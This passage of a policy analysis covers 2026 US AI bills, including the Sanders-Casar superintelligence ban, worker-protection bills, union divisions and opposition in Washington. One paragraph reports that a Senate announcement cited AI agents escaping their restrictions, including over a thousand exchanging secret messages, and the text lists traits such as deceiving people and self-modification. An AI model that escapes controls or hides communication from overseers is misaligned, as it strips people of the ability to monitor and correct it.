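The website is generally hostile to union leaders, so its reaction doesn't show how many union members agree. But the problem it describes is real. Someone who joined the movement because of jobs may have to ally with politicians who oppose much of what unions want, and may leave for reasons unrelated to AI.

The assembly produced a coalition of more than 50 groups to work on the state legislative sessions that begin in January 2027. The coalition also planned a national walkout for October 20. Kremer's group, Humans First, which also employs the left-wing organizer Alex McCoy, arranged a 35-stop bus tour against data centers.

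### The superintelligence bill left out jobs

Eight days after the assembly, Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. The official summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains nothing on jobs, wages or income support. Its main provisions are:

- a permanent ban on developing or using superintelligence
- a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has working safety rules
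- monitoring of advanced models, with power to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities
- up to 20 years in prison for people who break the rules, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
- a policy of seeking international agreements against superintelligence

Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, describe the bill's two sponsors as leading voices on the left about mass job loss. Yet the bill addresses loss of control and leaves out jobs, which is the opposite of what Leicht feared.

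Recent incidents probably explain much of this. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, focuses on AI agents that escaped their restrictions, including more than 1,000 at OpenAI that exchanged secret messages, and does not mention unemployment. The bill's named supporters also came from inside the industry. Cappelletti quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, who said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the present course.

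The bill might still protect many jobs. It defines superintelligence to include AI that can match, not just exceed, human performance across a broad range of mental tasks. AI that could match people at most office work would be the most useful kind for replacing them. Strict enforcement of the definition would therefore ban much of the technology that workers fear, but it would not help people who had already lost their jobs.

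The bill's critics also object mainly to that breadth. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that AI already in use has these traits by the sponsors' own account. People who expected the ban to stop a future danger might therefore find that it applies to products they use now.

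Some people who take AI's dangers seriously also had doubts. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and might accept a pause lasting several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach". None of these objections concerns job loss or income support, so bundling the two issues does not explain the bill's difficulties.

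### Bills for workers alone

Meanwhile, other legislators addressed job loss separately. In November 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner proposed that large companies and federal agencies send the Labor Department quarterly figures on jobs that AI had eliminated, created or left unfilled. Their bill could attract members of both parties partly because it would neither limit AI nor pay anyone a benefit.

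In July 2026, Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* reported another bipartisan effort in the Senate to measure AI's effects on work. By December, three states required employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026).

Giella also cites a count by Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs. Employers had blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts so far in 2026, about 2.6 times as many as by the same point in 2025. Part of that increase may reflect a change in the reasons employers give for job cuts.

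Two larger bills for workers followed the extinction warnings within weeks. Kelly, one of the senators who had responded to those warnings, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in late September. It would create a trust fund for workers and communities, funded by AI companies. He had proposed a similar fund in 2025, before the warnings, and continued to pursue the idea after them. Wyden's bill on unemployment benefits followed in October. Blake lists Elizabeth Warren, who had backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly, as one of its sponsors.

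The federal bills differ in how they treat the two concerns:

| Bill | Introduced | Dangerous AI | Jobs and income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Warner's layoff reports | November 2025 | No measures | Quarterly figures on AI's effects on jobs |
| Sanders's data center halt | March 2026 | Requires federal safety review | Requires protection of jobs and shared wealth |
| Sanders's wealth fund | June 2026 | Public votes in AI companies | Payments from AI shares |
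| Sanders and Casar's ban | September 2026 | Ban, pause and new agency | No measures |
| Kelly's trust fund | September 2026 | Not its subject | Training and a stronger safety net |
| Wyden's unemployment bill | October 2026 | Not its subject | Longer benefits for more workers |

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, so they are evidence about which problems legislators will take up, but not about whether legislators will solve them.

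The record is evidence against the distraction argument on that narrower question. However, senators had a reason to announce plans on every popular issue because a midterm election was approaching, and introducing a bill takes much less time than passing one.

Hawley also continued to work on both subjects. In 2025, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that on the day of the assembly, the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

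### When one bill would do better than two

Sanders moved from a combined bill in March to separate bills later in the year. Whether that was wise depends on how legislators react to a combined bill when they like only part of it.

Suppose 52 of the 100 senators would vote for a pause and 55 for longer unemployment benefits, including 40 who would vote for both. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote indefinitely, so both bills would fail. A combined bill would get 67 votes if every senator who liked at least one half voted for it, but only 40 if those who disliked either half voted against it.

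The surveys on climate packages suggest that voters often behave in the second way when an addition comes from the other party's agenda. Senator Mark Kelly might also lose supporters if he added a pause to his bill. The *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Kelly's office, quotes one supporter, former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, as saying that America must not leave workers behind "if we want to win the global AI competition." She supports helping workers as part of winning a competition that a pause would interrupt.

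Pairing extinction risk with child safety instead of job loss might work better. Senator Blackburn, one of the Republicans at the assembly, combined extinction risk with child safety, which came second to jobs in Seismic's message tests. Her office describes a bill that sets rules for chatbots used by children and creates a federal program to evaluate advanced AI for loss of control. This pairing avoids income support, which many Republicans oppose.

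### Unions want different things

Unions disagree about AI because it threatens some of their members and employs others. Electricians, pipefitters and laborers build data centers, and their unions have often supported new projects. The AFL-CIO includes those unions, and it also includes the teachers' and actors' unions. Building workers would lose jobs immediately if construction halted. The union jobs that Sanders's bill promises would come only after the halt ended, at a date nobody could predict.

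The superintelligence ban would hurt these workers less because it would not stop companies from building data centers. A pause might still reduce construction, since companies would have less reason to buy computing power for models they could not develop. Even so, the ban, which does not mention jobs, could divide unions less than the bill meant to protect jobs.

Unions can also have ties to the companies they criticize. Wilkins notes that Weingarten's federation received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The federation still supported a pause at the conference with Sanders, and it has praised Kelly's plan to tax large technology companies. Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, has also endorsed Kelly's bill. Building workers would not have to give anything up for a tax that funds training, so unions may find it easier to agree on.

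### Opposition from the White House and Congress

The administration mainly objects to limits on AI. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the United States could not impose a moratorium because China would overtake it. In November, Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* reported that Trump had told foreign leaders the United States opposed any robust regulation.

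These objections would apply to Sanders's construction halt and to the superintelligence ban, whether or not they included measures for workers. They apply much less to layoff reports or unemployment benefits. A jobs agenda might therefore advance while limits on advanced AI stall, but that would not prove that the jobs agenda had displaced those limits.

Sanders thinks Trump is mainly worried about what a slowdown would do to the economy. If so, economic fears are hindering action on extinction risk, though they can also encourage it. A voter afraid of losing a job to AI may want a pause, but one afraid of a stock market crash may not.

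In September, electricity prices were ahead of both concerns in line for a House vote. NPR reported that representatives were about to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to stop data centers from raising household electricity bills. Voters can already see this cost, and the bill would not require Congress to decide how dangerous AI is or how many jobs it will replace. If legislative time is scarce, both concerns may be losing more of it to electricity prices than to each other.

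### Plans for 2027

Casar has since chosen a narrower goal. Reason reports that in November he said banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would address the process that most worries forecasters like Lifland and colleagues, and critics would find it harder to claim that it outlaws ordinary chatbots.

But a narrower ban, on AI self-improvement alone, would protect fewer jobs. The September bill would forbid AI that matched people across a broad range of tasks, whether people or AI designed it. The narrower ban would let companies develop such AI and sell it to employers, as long as people did the research. Job losses would probably come more slowly, since AI would improve more slowly, but workers would eventually need separate help.

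In early December, Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech and repeated his larger demand for a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek. The coalition from the assembly is turning to the states, where legislators have already passed safety rules and layoff disclosure laws in separate bills.
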